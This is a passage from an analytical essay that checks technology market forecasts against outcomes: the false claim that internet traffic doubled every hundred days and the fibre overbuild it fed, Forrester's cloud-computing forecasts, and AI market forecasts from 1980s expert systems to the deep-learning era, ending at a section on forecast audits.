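| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

By 2000, the projection was at least 1,000 times too high. It would have meant traffic of about 750,000 bits a second, day and night, for each of the 150 million Americans online. Odlyzko pointed out in *Internet growth* that most of them had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits a second and used them for less than an hour a day.

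It was just as easy to forecast too little traffic. Extending the yearly doubling of 1990 to 1994 would have given about 1,000 terabytes a month for December 2000, when actual traffic was 20 to 34 times that. By the end of 1996 the burst had lifted traffic to about 23 times the level that yearly doubling would have produced, after which yearly doubling resumed. On a logarithmic scale this was a break in level, but the telecoms industry mistook it for a break in trend, meaning a lasting change in the growth rate.

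Odlyzko's estimates have wide margins, and he used "doubling" loosely for anything from 70% to 150% a year. Some experts thought growth was faster. The consultancy RHK put it at about 200% a year, and the internet pioneer Larry Roberts estimated that traffic was growing fourfold a year in the first half of 2001, though Caslon notes that Odlyzko questioned Roberts's estimate. All of these estimates are far below 12.6-fold a year.

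The slower rate also gave a good forecast. In October 1998 Coffman and Odlyzko expected data traffic to overtake voice traffic on American long-distance networks around 2002. By their later estimates, internet traffic reached 80,000 to 140,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2002, compared with 53,000 for voice two years earlier. They made both the forecast and the estimates, so the check isn't independent, but their simple rule held up for five years.

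Projecting a short burst of growth far into the future is an old mistake. The number of modems in the United States grew by about 60% a year from 1965 to 1970, and at that rate the country would have had about 200 billion of them by 2000. Forecasters around 1970 instead projected growth of 25% to 30% a year, which seems to have matched actual growth in the 1970s. *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) also quotes a story from the British railway boom of the 1840s about a man hired to estimate traffic for a new line. He counted the sheep in a town on the day of its fair, assumed the same number every day of the year, and then doubled or tripled the result to allow for development.

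### How the claim spread

Accounts of the claim's origin differ in detail, but all lead to the telecoms company WorldCom and its internet subsidiary UUNet. Laser Focus World's *an unsolved mystery* reports that an industry association traced it to a WorldCom press release of February 1997. Dreazen found an early version in a 1997 paper that quoted UUNet's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce repeated the claim as fact in *The Emerging Digital Economy*. The press passed it on, and companies could then cite the government for it. Dreazen reports that WorldCom was the only source for both the Commerce Department's figure and a similar one from the FCC.

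WorldCom said later that the figure referred to the capacity of its network. Odlyzko (2010), in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, agrees that for most of 1997 to 2001 its executives were talking about capacity, and only UUNet's. Reporters and investors took them to mean all internet traffic. UUNet did not always distinguish the two either. In September 2000 its chief operating officer told the Washington Post that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years, which would be a millionfold increase.

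Anyone who checked the claims about internet growth could have seen problems with them. In an interview early in 1998, WorldCom's John Sidgmore said that internet revenue was doubling each year and that the bandwidth of UUNet's links was growing tenfold. UUNet's prices had not fallen enough to explain the difference. In March 2000 the chairman of the London Internet Exchange said that its traffic doubled about every hundred days. In *Internet traffic growth*, Odlyzko checked the exchange's own statistics for the previous year and found that doubling had taken more than 200 days.

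Many engineers already knew that internet traffic was growing more slowly than claimed. In November 1997 Vint Cerf, an internet designer then working at the carrier MCI, wrote that MCI's backbone traffic was growing by 100% a year, after 500% the year before, in a message archived at Columbia University. In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of a network operators' mailing list what they had believed, and reported the answers in his *summary on Internet traffic growth myths*. Veterans at large carriers had been sure by the late 1990s that the claim was false, but did not want to embarrass colleagues in front of outsiders. The claim was also useful inside companies, because nobody looked closely at expansion plans when the internet was thought to be growing explosively.

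At the end of 2000, managers of AT&T's internet service were also still telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. They had not heard that AT&T's own researchers had found slower growth. Odlyzko persuaded them at a meeting. AT&T's traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so the lower figure meant that its market share was doubling instead of shrinking. Many at the meeting seemed disappointed. Odlyzko thought this was partly because a falling share had been a good argument for more money.

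### What it did to fibre investment

More than a dozen companies built expensive fibre-optic networks for the traffic they expected. Odlyzko estimates that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the miles of long-distance fibre in the United States grew fivefold, and new equipment that sends many colours of light down one strand raised the capacity of each strand a hundredfold. Together these changes increased capacity 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

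The fourfold figure combines the growth of internet, private-line and voice use. At the end of 1997 the internet used about 10% of long-distance bandwidth and was growing by 100% a year. Private business lines used 45% and grew by 40%, and voice used 45% and grew by 10%. Over four years that gives 0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴, which is about 4. If the internet's part had doubled every 100 days instead, it alone would have needed about 2,500 times the bandwidth of the whole 1997 network, and a 500-fold expansion would have been too small.

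Builders and their bankers also believed that any new capacity would fill up. The Wall Street analyst Jack Grubman wrote in 1998 that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used." That year JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its link to North America and announced that usage had risen quickly. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the network's daily records and found that traffic had grown by less than a third.

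Dreazen reported that by 2002 companies were using only 2.7% of the installed fibre in the United States. Bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years, so capacity that had cost $100 now cost about $12. Most of the long-distance data carriers had filed for bankruptcy. Odlyzko put the cost of the unneeded networks at $150 billion in America and $50 billion elsewhere. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) repeats these estimates from The Economist.

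How much of this to blame on one false statistic is debatable. Kevin Werbach, a former FCC official, told Dreazen that nobody had forced these companies to build so many redundant networks. The companies also overlooked the new equipment their own suppliers were selling, which by Odlyzko's figures would have met the growth in demand 25 times over on the old fibre.

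## Cloud computing: forecast totals and forecast parts

Cloud computing means renting computing over the internet and paying by use, instead of buying servers and software. Amazon began renting out servers and storage in 2006. In April 2011, Forrester forecast in *Sizing the Cloud* that the worldwide market would grow from $40.7 billion in 2011 to $241 billion in 2020.

Forrester's $241 billion forecast covered more than public cloud. In November 2020 Gartner (2020) estimated that customers would spend $257.5 billion that year on public cloud services alone. That is only 7% more than Forrester's figure, which makes the forecast look more accurate than it was.

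### What the total included

In a public cloud, many customers share the provider's machines. A private cloud is a company's own data centre, where staff can help themselves to computing as if they were renting it. Forrester also counted virtual private clouds, which an outside provider runs with more privacy than a public cloud. SiliconIndia's *Global cloud computing market to touch $241 Billion by 2020* (2011) gives the 2020 forecasts as $159.3 billion for public cloud, $66.4 billion for virtual private cloud and $15.9 billion for private cloud.

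The figure to compare with Gartner's is therefore $159.3 billion. Gartner's estimate was 1.6 times that, so Forrester underestimated growth by about 5.5% a year. This is respectable for a nine-year forecast of a young market, though much less impressive than a 7% miss.

Virtual private cloud could arguably count as public cloud, since customers rent it too. That would raise the 2011 forecast to $226 billion and cut the miss to 14%. However, Forrester used the lower figure of $160 billion when it updated its forecast. Its new public cloud forecast for 2020 was $191 billion, up 20%, according to Firstpost's *Public cloud market set for 'hypergrowth'* (2014). Forrester's *Public Cloud Market Will Grow To $236 Billion In 2020* (2016) raised the forecast by another 23%, according to Nextgov's *Cloud's long shadow darkens prospects for on-prem systems* (2016). Repeated revisions in the same direction,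 like these two, are worth looking for in any forecaster's record.

In April 2021, Gartner (2021) also revised its estimate of 2020 public cloud spending to $270 billion, 5% more than its estimate five months earlier.

### Opening up the total

Both firms divided public cloud by what the customer rents. Software as a service is a finished application, such as a sales database that staff open in a browser. A platform is a set of tools for building and running one's own applications, and infrastructure is the underlying servers and storage. Business process services cover the most. Rigsby, in *Forrester Predicts SaaS Will Own All Other Cloud Segments*, compares them to moving the whole payroll department to the cloud, not just the payroll software. The 2011 forecasts below come from Software Strategies Blog's *Sizing the Public Cloud Computing Market*, except for infrastructure, where TahawulTech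 quotes Forrester's report directly.

| Public cloud in 2020 | Forrester's forecast, 2011 | Gartner's estimate, November 2020 | Estimate ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $132.5bn | $101.5bn | 0.8 |
| Business processes | $10.0bn | $44.7bn | 4.5 |
| Platforms | $11.9bn | $43.8bn | 3.7 |
| Infrastructure | $4.8bn | $51.4bn | 11 |
| Management, security and desktops | none listed | $16.1bn | |
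| Total | $159.3bn | $257.5bn | 1.6 |

The two firms probably drew the line between software and business processes in different places. Together, these two parts come to $142.5 billion in Forrester's forecast and nearly the same, $146.2 billion, in Gartner's estimate. Most of the forecast error was in platforms and infrastructure, where Forrester forecast $17 billion and Gartner estimated $95 billion.

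Forrester's forecast was least accurate for infrastructure. Gartner's November estimate, made six weeks before the end of 2020, was also too low, by a fifth. The following June, Gartner (2021) put sellers' infrastructure revenue for 2020 at $64.3 billion, more than 13 times Forrester's forecast. A change of definition can't explain much of the gap between Gartner's two figures, because its figures for 2019 differ by only 3% between the two releases.

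Forrester's revisions show where it changed its mind:

| Source | Platforms and infrastructure | Everything else | Total for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, 2011 | $17bn | $143bn | $159bn |
| Forrester, 2014 | $44bn | $147bn | $191bn |
| Forrester, 2016 | $64bn | $172bn | $236bn |
| Gartner, November 2020 | $95bn | $162bn | $258bn |

Almost all of the 2014 increase came from platforms and infrastructure. In 2016 Forrester raised its forecasts in both columns and came within 9% of Gartner's total, but its forecast was still a third too low for platforms and infrastructure and slightly too high for the rest. A company planning data centres would have needed the first column, and a company selling office software would have needed the second.

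Forrester's use of the term had also changed by the time it published its predictions for 2020. It wrote of a "$75.4 billion public cloud market", which must leave out most software. Anyone who compared that figure with the $159.3 billion forecast in 2011 would conclude that the earlier forecast was about double what it should have been.

### Why infrastructure was supposed to shrink

In the 2011 report, infrastructure revenue rises from $2.9 billion to a peak of $5.9 billion in 2014, stagnates, and then falls to $4.8 billion in 2020. (Trend Micro gives the peak as $5.4 billion in 2017, which conflicts with the passage TahawulTech quotes.) Forrester analysts Stefan Ried and Holger Kisker expected "significant commoditisation, price deterioration and margin pressure" after 2014.

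A commodity is a product that is much the same whoever sells it, so sellers compete mainly on price. Rented servers looked like a commodity because providers were quickly copying Amazon's standardised service. The chips inside the servers were also getting cheaper every year. Forrester said in its announcement of the report that its method accounted for the point at which each market would saturate and for how commoditisation would affect prices. Forrester expected adoption of infrastructure to stay high while the market shrank because of "Moore's law of commoditizing prices". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

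Prices did fall. But spending is price times quantity, and what happens to it depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity ε is the same at every price P, then:

Quantity = A × P^(−ε), so spending = A × P^(1 − ε)

A is a constant that sets the size of the market. Suppose a company rents 100 servers at $1 an hour each, and the price halves. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rents 141 servers and its bill falls from $100 an hour to $71. With an elasticity of 1, it rents 200 and the bill stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, it rents 400 and the bill rises to $200. A forecaster who predicts the price correctly but misjudges the elasticity can therefore be wrong about whether spending rises or falls.

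CloudPundit's *AWS 2Q14 and why the sky is not falling* (2014), by the Gartner analyst Lydia Leong, reports that many of Gartner's clients expected the big providers to cut prices by 30% every year. Six years of such cuts would leave the price at 12% of its 2014 level. At that price, Forrester's forecast would require customers to rent about seven times as much computing in 2020 as in 2014. By Gartner's figures, infrastructure spending rose about fivefold, which at the same price means 44 times as much computing. Actual cuts may have been smaller than the expected 30%, but the gap between the two multiples is wide at any plausible rate.

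### What happened when Amazon cut its prices

Amazon provided something close to a test in the spring of 2014, when competition from Google pushed it to cut prices at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), by 28% to 51%. AWS sales fell from $1,050 million in the first quarter to $1,005 million in the second, then rose to $1,169 million in the third and $1,420 million in the fourth. For the second quarter of 2015, Amazon (2015) reported $1,824 million, 81% more than a year earlier.

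These numbers are not enough to estimate an elasticity, because other things were changing too. Amazon's finance chief said that usage in the quarter after the cut was up 90% on the year before, though AIwire (2014) points out that it was not clear what the figure measured. *Amazon Reveals AWS Cloud Earnings for First Time* (Rama, 2015) reports that Amazon also described 90% as its steady rate of growth. So the cut did not visibly speed up usage growth. New customers were arriving quickly anyway, and in the short run the lower prices reduced what Amazon earned from them.

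In Leong's explanation, price cuts attract customers over several years. A company that builds its own data centre fixes its costs for three to five years, while one that rents can expect its costs to keep falling. Each cut therefore makes building harder to justify and brings in customers who would otherwise have bought their own machines. Leong also denied that this was a commodity market. She thought customers were mainly paying for software that automates the running of computers, and that providers would come to earn most of their profit from services built on top of the servers, such as databases. That would raise spending even if nobody responded to the price of a bare server, so elasticity is probably only part of the explanation.

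Profits are another check on the commodity theory. Amazon's operating margin on AWS, the share of sales left after operating costs, fell from 23% to under 8% when Amazon cut prices, as Forrester's analysts would have expected. But the margin recovered, and Amazon (2016) reported 28.5% for the last quarter of 2015.

Forrester had also expected some customers to move to virtual private clouds, so its forecast for that market should include part of the missing spending. On the generous assumption that all $66.4 billion of that market was infrastructure, the combined forecast would have been $71 billion, close to Gartner's $64.3 billion. But Forrester described virtual private clouds as closely integrated with customers' existing systems, and expected them to outgrow the standardised service that Amazon had pioneered. Yet in 2020 Amazon still had 41% of Gartner's infrastructure market.

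Other forecasters avoided the mistake. Gartner expected infrastructure to grow from $3.7 billion in 2011 to $10.5 billion in 2014, according to Nachmani, a cloud blogger. The growth rate in Gartner (2015) implies that the 2014 market was about $12.4 billion, or 1.2 times the forecast. Forrester had expected the market to peak that year at less than half that size. Gartner also forecast in 2015 that the market would grow by 29.1% a year until 2019, which gives $44.6 billion, and it later counted $45.7 billion for 2019. That forecast was easier because the growth was plain in the data by 2015, but it was still very accurate for a five-year horizon.

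In *Public Cloud Is Poised To Surpass $1 Trillion By 2026*, from 2022, Forrester forecast nearly $496 billion for cloud infrastructure services in 2026. That was about a hundred times what it had once expected for 2020, though the 2022 category may be wider. Forrester still expected infrastructure to become more of a commodity.

### Forecasting a business that Amazon did not disclose

Until April 2015, Amazon did not publish the sales of AWS, the largest seller in the market. It included them in a line called "Other", together with advertising and credit cards, so analysts had to guess how much AWS sold.

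In August 2010 two UBS analysts, Brian Pitz and Brian Fitzgerald, estimated that AWS would bring in $500 million that year, $750 million in 2011 and $2.54 billion in 2014. According to Om.co's *How Big is Amazon's Cloud Computing Business?*, they started from IDC's forecast that cloud spending would grow from $22 billion in 2010 to $55 billion in 2014, and took the part for servers and storage, which would reach $15 billion to $20 billion. AWS's actual sales in 2014 were $4.64 billion, 1.8 times the UBS forecast, which is equivalent to about 16% a year of unforeseen growth over four years.

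The error in UBS's forecast came from Amazon's share of the market, not from IDC's total. In late 2014 IDC estimated that year's cloud spending at $56.6 billion (MacTech, 2014), within 3% of what it had forecast four years earlier. UBS's forecast of the size of the server and storage market was, if anything, too high compared with Gartner's figure of $12.4 billion for infrastructure. UBS gave Amazon about a seventh of the market, but AWS sales in 2014 were equal to more than a third of Gartner's figure, though some of those sales came from other services.

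The UBS figures also imply growth of almost exactly 50% a year from the 2010 estimate, so any error in that estimate, which nobody outside Amazon could check, carried through to 2014. CRN's *Amazon Cloud Revenue Could Exceed $500 Million In 2010* (2010) reports that Citigroup had estimated $650 million for the same year, and calls the two estimates "in line". Growing Citigroup's figure at UBS's rate gives $3.3 billion for 2014, which would have removed more than 40% of the miss on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from underestimating growth, which analysts couldn't measure either. Actual growth must have averaged between 63% and 75% a year, depending on which bank was right about 2010.

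The secrecy also affected estimates of the whole market, because a research firm that adds up sellers' revenue had to estimate the figure for the largest seller.

Still, an outsider could infer a good deal from the "Other" line. In 2011 Cloudscaling noticed that "Other" had become Amazon's fastest-growing line, at more than 80% a year. It estimated that AWS revenue would be about $1 billion that year and could reach $4 billion in 2013 if the trend continued. Amazon's later figures imply about $3.1 billion for 2013, so the projection was nearly 30% too high. Over two years that is an error of about 13% a year, not much better than UBS's, but the projection would have alerted a rival or an investor to how large AWS was becoming.

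The line could also mislead. After the 2014 price cuts, growth in "Other" dropped to 38%, and VentureBeat (2014) reported that AWS had slowed a lot. AWS growth had indeed fallen from 69% to 43%, but the slowdown was over within a year. An analyst with the quarterly AWS figures could have seen sales rising again by the autumn, when they passed their pre-cut level.

Amazon (2015) first reported AWS separately on 23 April 2015, with first-quarter sales of $1.57 billion. By then, outside estimates of its size were fairly close. Darrow (2015), in *Amazon Web Services is a $5 billion business*, mentions an analyst's estimate that AWS made up 90% of "Other", and its actual share of the North American "Other" line in 2014 was 86%. Deutsche Bank had guessed $6 billion a year, but thought the business was unprofitable. Amazon reported that AWS made an operating profit of $265 million for the quarter,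 17% of sales.

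## Artificial intelligence before ChatGPT: forecasts from 1985 to 2022

Research firms were forecasting a market for artificial intelligence (AI) long before they forecast one for cloud computing. In the mid-1980s, that market consisted mainly of expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules and applied them to a user's case to recommend a decision. Programmers wrote the rules after interviewing specialists. An exhibit at The Computer Museum described industrial systems for tasks from canning soup to planning space missions.

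### What forecasters expected in 1985

INPUT's *Information Services Markets* (1985) estimated that customers spent $65 million on AI in 1984. It forecast that this spending would grow 50% a year from 1985, reaching $885 million in 1990.

| Part of the AI market | 1985 | 1990 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-system applications | $55m | $455m | 53% |
| Expert-system generators | $20m | $230m | 63% |
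| Natural language systems | $40m | $200m | 38% |
| Total | $115m | $885m | 50% |

Generators were toolkits for building expert systems, and INPUT included the programming languages Lisp and Prolog in this category. Natural language systems let people question a database in typed English. INPUT left out robots, machine vision, speech recognition and specialised computers sold without added software. It reasoned that commercial vision and speech products mostly matched patterns, which did not require AI methods.

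INPUT based the forecast on press and government reports and on interviews that asked vendors how fast they expected to grow. It also saw many of the obstacles. A toolkit could cost $80,000 and the workstation to run it another $30,000, few people knew how to turn a specialist's knowledge into rules, and early sales of toolkits had been slow. INPUT still expected growth of about 36% a year after 1987, half the earlier rate.

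Other forecasts were bolder. The Government of Canada (1985) thought the world market for expert systems alone could pass $1.2 billion within five years. INPUT's *Artificial Intelligence* (1986) forecast that the AI market in France, Italy, Britain and West Germany would grow from nearly $80 million to over $800 million in five years. INPUT pointed to the governments and computer makers that had invested in AI, and wrote that if the technology had no commercial future, "all of these organisations have got it wrong and wasted a lot of money."

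### What AI companies earned

Forecasts made in 1986 for the 1990 AI market ranged from $2 billion, in the magazine Financial World, to $12 billion, by the consultancy Arthur D. Little. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, compares these with actual revenue of about $400 million. By that figure, Arthur D. Little's forecast was 30 times actual revenue, and one by INPUT was 2.2 times. The $400 million is a rough average of published figures, which varied widely. If it includes Lisp machines, the specialised computers that INPUT left out, INPUT's forecast was further off.

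INPUT's forecast for toolkits came closest. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) estimated that American vendors earned about $80 million from toolkits in 1989, or $105 million with consulting. INPUT had forecast $170 million for that year, including programming languages. But the actual revenue is uncertain. Cutter's newsletter said its staff had gathered figures from vendors and customers and "massaged" them until they seemed consistent. The research firm Ovum's figures were about twice Cutter's, which would make INPUT's forecast roughly right. Cutter suspected that Ovum had overlooked discounts.

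INPUT's forecast for natural language systems went wrong almost at once. The firm expected spending to quadruple in 1985, from $10 million to $40 million. The market leader, Artificial Intelligence Corporation, had sales of about $4 million in 1984, or 40% of the total, and Phillips reports that its 1985 revenue was $4.5 million. If INPUT had been right, the leader's share would have fallen to 11% in a year.

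Applications, the largest part of the forecast, probably fell furthest short. INPUT expected companies to build expert systems with the toolkits and resell them to others in their industry, bringing spending to $300 million by 1989. Cutter found that the early sellers of ready-made expert systems had failed. It identified about $45 million of consulting work, but that figure left out some military projects and sales of small packaged systems.

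Even one-year forecasts were too high. Cutter had predicted that vendors would sell 7,000 mid-priced toolkits and 400 mainframe toolkits in 1989, but they sold about 4,500 and 237. In the same issue, it declared that "the AI winter is over" and forecast that toolkit income would rise by a third in 1990.

### Why the boom ended

Cutter's figures show toolkit income rising by about a fifth in 1989, although people often describe the end of the boom as a collapse in demand. The collapse was mostly among companies that had raised money and hired staff for a much larger market. Teknowledge, one of the best-known vendors, lost $10 million in 1988 on revenue of $14 million. Palladian Software took more than $20 million from investors and closed in 1989.

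Phillips blames the companies' business model for much of this. They sold toolkits as finished products, but most customers needed months of help to build anything useful. Vendors therefore became consultants, whose revenue grows only as fast as they can hire. Customers also had to adopt Lisp, which few corporate programmers knew, and link the new system to databases written in other languages.

Falling hardware prices, which INPUT had listed as a reason for growth, hurt many of the sellers. Ordinary workstations and personal computers became fast enough to run AI software, so customers no longer needed Lisp machines. The price of a machine from Symbolics, the leading maker, fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. Lisp Machines Inc., a rival, went bankrupt in 1987.

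Cheap toolkits had a similar effect. VP-Expert sold for $249 or less, and Cutter estimated that its total sales doubled to 60,000 copies in 1989. Yet vendors' income from small toolkits fell from $11 million to $6.5 million. Cloud computing customers responded to lower prices by renting far more, but most toolkit buyers were schools and people trying out the technology, who had little reason to buy a second copy.

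The programs themselves were also hard to maintain. Software Memories' *AI memories*, by an analyst who worked with the vendors, says that large sets of rules were difficult to debug and that the systems could not learn from data. Below the article, an engineer who worked on XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment used to configure customers' orders, recalls that new rules would send the program into an endless loop and that finding the cause took hours. Each addition to an expert system could therefore make the next one harder to add.

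DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had accounted for a large part of the market, but Phillips says it began to cut its AI funding in the late 1980s.

Market-size figures missed much of the benefit of expert systems. American Express earned a return of 45% to 67% from the productivity savings of a system that helped to approve credit-card purchases, but the market figures include only what it paid for the system. At a conference in 1984, a United Airlines employee claimed that a flight-pricing system was earning the airline more than $100 million a year. United had built the system in-house, so it added nothing to the market figures. Techniques that worked also went into other software, where they were no longer called AI. Phillips's title comes from an industry complaint that people stopped calling a program AI once it succeeded.

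### The quiet years

By 2003 few companies sold anything under the name of AI, but forecasters still reported a large market. McKellar's *Artificial intelligence*, an article in the trade magazine KMWorld, cites a forecast by Business Communications Company (BCC) that worldwide sales would grow by 12.2% a year, from $11.9 billion in 2002 to $21 billion in 2007. It also cites a US Commerce Department estimate of $900 million for 1993. The 1993 and 2002 figures imply that the market grew by about a third a year during a period when AI was out of fashion.

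It is much more likely that BCC was counting different things. The Commerce Department had included robotics, speech recognition and search. In 2003 BCC counted expert systems, neural networks (programs that learn from examples), belief networks (which reason with probabilities), agents (which carry out tasks for a user) and decision support systems. Decision support can mean almost any software that helps managers analyse figures, so it may account for much of the increase. In 1985 INPUT had advised AI vendors to use terms such as "decision support" because customers found AI jargon confusing.

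BCC expected the strongest growth to come from adding AI to existing products, such as software for managing customer relationships. Suppose a company sells a customer database for $100,000, then adds a neural network that predicts which customers will leave and raises the price by $5,000. A forecaster could count either $5,000 or $105,000 as AI revenue. If the company added the feature for free, the forecaster could count either nothing or $100,000. In 1985, INPUT quoted a software manager who predicted that "anything that contains a slick algorithm will be declared to possess AI."

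BCC's forecast is therefore almost impossible to score. IDC later estimated the 2016 AI market at $8 billion, two thirds of BCC's figure for 2002. AI sales almost certainly did not shrink over those fourteen years, so the two firms must have defined the market differently.

### The deep-learning wave

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, greatly improved image and speech recognition from about 2012. INPUT had left these pattern-matching products out of its AI market in 1985.

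In 2016, IDC forecast that revenue from cognitive systems and artificial intelligence would grow from nearly $8 billion that year to more than $47 billion in 2020, or 55% a year (Help Net Security, *Cognitive systems and artificial intelligence revenues to reach $47 billion in 2020*, 2016). The forecast covered software, which made up nearly half of the revenue, as well as servers, storage, and consulting and other services.

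In August 2020 IDC's *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Is Expected to Double in Four Years* (2020) put that year's spending at $50.1 billion. The earlier forecast was within 7% of this, which is very accurate for a market that was expected to grow sixfold. But the $50.1 billion came from IDC's Spending Guide, while IDC's AI Tracker put revenue for the same year at $156.5 billion (IDC, 2020). Later Tracker releases give totals and growth rates for 2021, from which the 2020 total can be calculated.

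| IDC source | AI market in 2020 | Multiple of the 2016 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Spending Guide, August 2020 | $50bn | 1.1 |
| Tracker, August 2020 | $157bn | 3.3 |
| Tracker, February 2021 | $281bn | 6.0 |
| Tracker, September 2022 | $318bn | 6.8 |

Most of the gap comes from applications. In the Tracker, AI applications account for $120.4 billion and the software platforms for building AI for $4.3 billion (IT-Online, 2020). By 2022 the Tracker's total included what IDC (2022) called "AI non-centric" applications, presumably products that use some AI but are not built around it. The 2016 forecast expected applications to make up about 39% of the market in 2020, compared with 77% in the Tracker, so the Spending Guide is probably the fairer comparison for judging that forecast. Someone who used the Tracker instead would conclude that IDC had been wrong by a factor of three to seven.

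The same problem affects IDC's forecasts for 2024. Within about six months, IDC published figures of $110 billion in its Spending Guide and over $300 billion in its Tracker, then raised the Tracker figure to $554.3 billion in the next edition. In August 2024, IDC (2024) expected organisations to spend $235 billion that year, so its earlier forecasts ranged from less than half to more than twice that amount.

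The Spending Guide is again the best match, since the 2024 figure comes from its successor. The outcome was 2.1 times that forecast, or about 21% a year of growth that IDC had not foreseen. Some of the gap may come from a change of definition, because IDC's *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Forecast to Reach $632 Billion in 2028* (2024) includes "AI-enabled applications". But generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, also arrived in the meantime, with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

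### Forrester's case for a small market

In 2020, Forrester's *Sizing The AI Software Market* gave a deliberately cautious forecast of $37 billion in worldwide AI software sales in 2025. Forrester noted that many investors and analysts, including the research firm Tractica, expected more.

Forrester divided the market into four parts. The largest, at $13 billion in 2025, would be "maker platforms", its term for products that supply general-purpose AI algorithms and data. New applications built around AI, such as medical diagnosis tools, would bring in almost $10 billion. The rest would come from platforms for particular functions, such as computer vision, and from existing products that used AI to stand out.

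Forrester mainly argued that most software companies were adding AI to their products without charging for it. When only one accounting program can read invoices automatically, its maker can charge extra. Once every program can do it, customers expect it, and the extra charge disappears even though more people use the feature. Forrester expected this to happen across the industry, so it predicted that revenue growth would flatten in 2024 and that sales of existing products with premium AI features would start to shrink after 2023. It also pointed out that companies were building many AI applications for their own use, which produce no sales.

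This was a sensible reading of history. In the 1980s the value of expert systems had gone to the companies that used them, and the techniques had become part of other products. Forrester also counted AI revenue only where somebody paid for AI, which makes its forecast more useful than one that counts every program with an AI feature.

The prediction about timing was wrong. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly about $4 billion in 2024 and $13 billion in 2025, so the best-known seller of AI software roughly tripled its sales just after the market was supposed to level off. Its 2025 revenue alone was about a third of what Forrester had forecast for the whole industry. The comparison is inexact because much of OpenAI's revenue comes from individual subscribers, and Forrester was writing about software for businesses. But the model access that OpenAI sells to software developers fits easily into Forrester's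 "maker platforms" category.

Forrester's forecast of $37 billion in software sales for 2025 was probably too low, perhaps by a factor of two or more, but a precise multiple would require applying Forrester's definitions to 2025 sales. IDC's figure for 2024 was $235 billion, including hardware and services. If software made up more than 16% of that, sales had passed Forrester's forecast a year early. Software was nearly half of the market in IDC's 2016 forecast, though heavy spending on chips and data centres has probably reduced its share since. IDC may also count the full price of some applications that Forrester would have left out.

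Part of the argument about absorption held up. In January 2025 Google stopped selling its Gemini assistant as an extra to business customers of its office software, and instead included it in the standard plans and raised their prices slightly. Microsoft, however, launched its Copilot assistant for office software in 2023 as an add-on costing $30 per user per month.

### What forecasters could have seen by 2022

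Several pieces of public evidence pointed to a larger market. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that language models improve along a smooth curve as their makers train them with more computation. Their measure was the loss, L, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If C is the amount of computation used in training, then:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

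Ten times as much computation thus cuts the loss by about 11%. This relationship held over many orders of magnitude, so a developer could estimate in advance how much a larger model would reduce the loss. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a model more than 100 times the size of its predecessor. It could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples, with no further training. OpenAI began selling access to it later that year.

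Computation was also becoming more productive. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 better methods alone had cut the computation needed to train an image classifier to the standard of 2012 by a factor of 44. Chips had improved as well.

These results weakened both of Forrester's arguments, though none contains a revenue figure. Companies built AI applications for themselves because each task needed its own data and trained model. If one general model could do many tasks from a few examples, companies could rent it instead, and internal spending that market figures had missed would become sales. Large models also need expensive computing for every request, so a software company has good reason to charge for features that use them, while it can give away a feature that costs almost nothing to run. A forecaster in 2020 could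 have added a scenario in which general models replaced custom ones, and given it a modest probability.

In September 2022, more than two years after GPT-3, IDC still expected AI revenue to grow just under 20% a year over the next five years. This was understandable, since GPT-3 made many mistakes and assuming a steady trend had worked well for IDC. Forecasters also had reason to distrust a good demonstration because of what happened in the 1980s. XCON had worked and hardware was getting cheaper then too, but Arthur D. Little's $12 billion forecast showed the risk of extrapolating from such signs.

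The scaling results measured how a language model's performance improved as developers put more into it. Forecasters had no such measurement for expert systems, where adding rules made a system harder to maintain and nobody could say how much better it would be. With language models, a forecaster could at least project performance and cost, and then ask which jobs customers would pay for at each level. The last step was the least reliable, because no one had good data on how much better a model had to be before people would pay for it.

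## Audits: how often technology forecasts come true

Writers still repeat the forecast of 900,000 mobile phone subscribers because it was wrong by a factor of 121. They rarely mention forecasts that were about right, so a collection of famous failures cannot show how often forecasts fail. If a research firm publishes 1,000 forecasts and a journalist later picks out the five worst, the article will look much the same whether 50 or 500 of the firm's forecasts failed. Measuring the failure rate requires an audit, in which someone collects forecasts without regard to how they turned out and scores them all by the same rule.

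The choice of market can mislead too. People go back to old forecasts for mobile phones because that market became huge, and old forecasts for a huge market tend to be too low. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019), a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, complained that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting is possible rest on a few hand-picked forecasts that look prescient or failed badly. Muehlhauser looked for audits of large sets of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found only a handful.

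### Scoring events

Most of these audits score events, such as the arrival of a working product, rather than market sizes. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used forecasts that gave a year for a technological event. It counted a forecast as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 about 2010 would succeed if the event came between 2007 and 2013.

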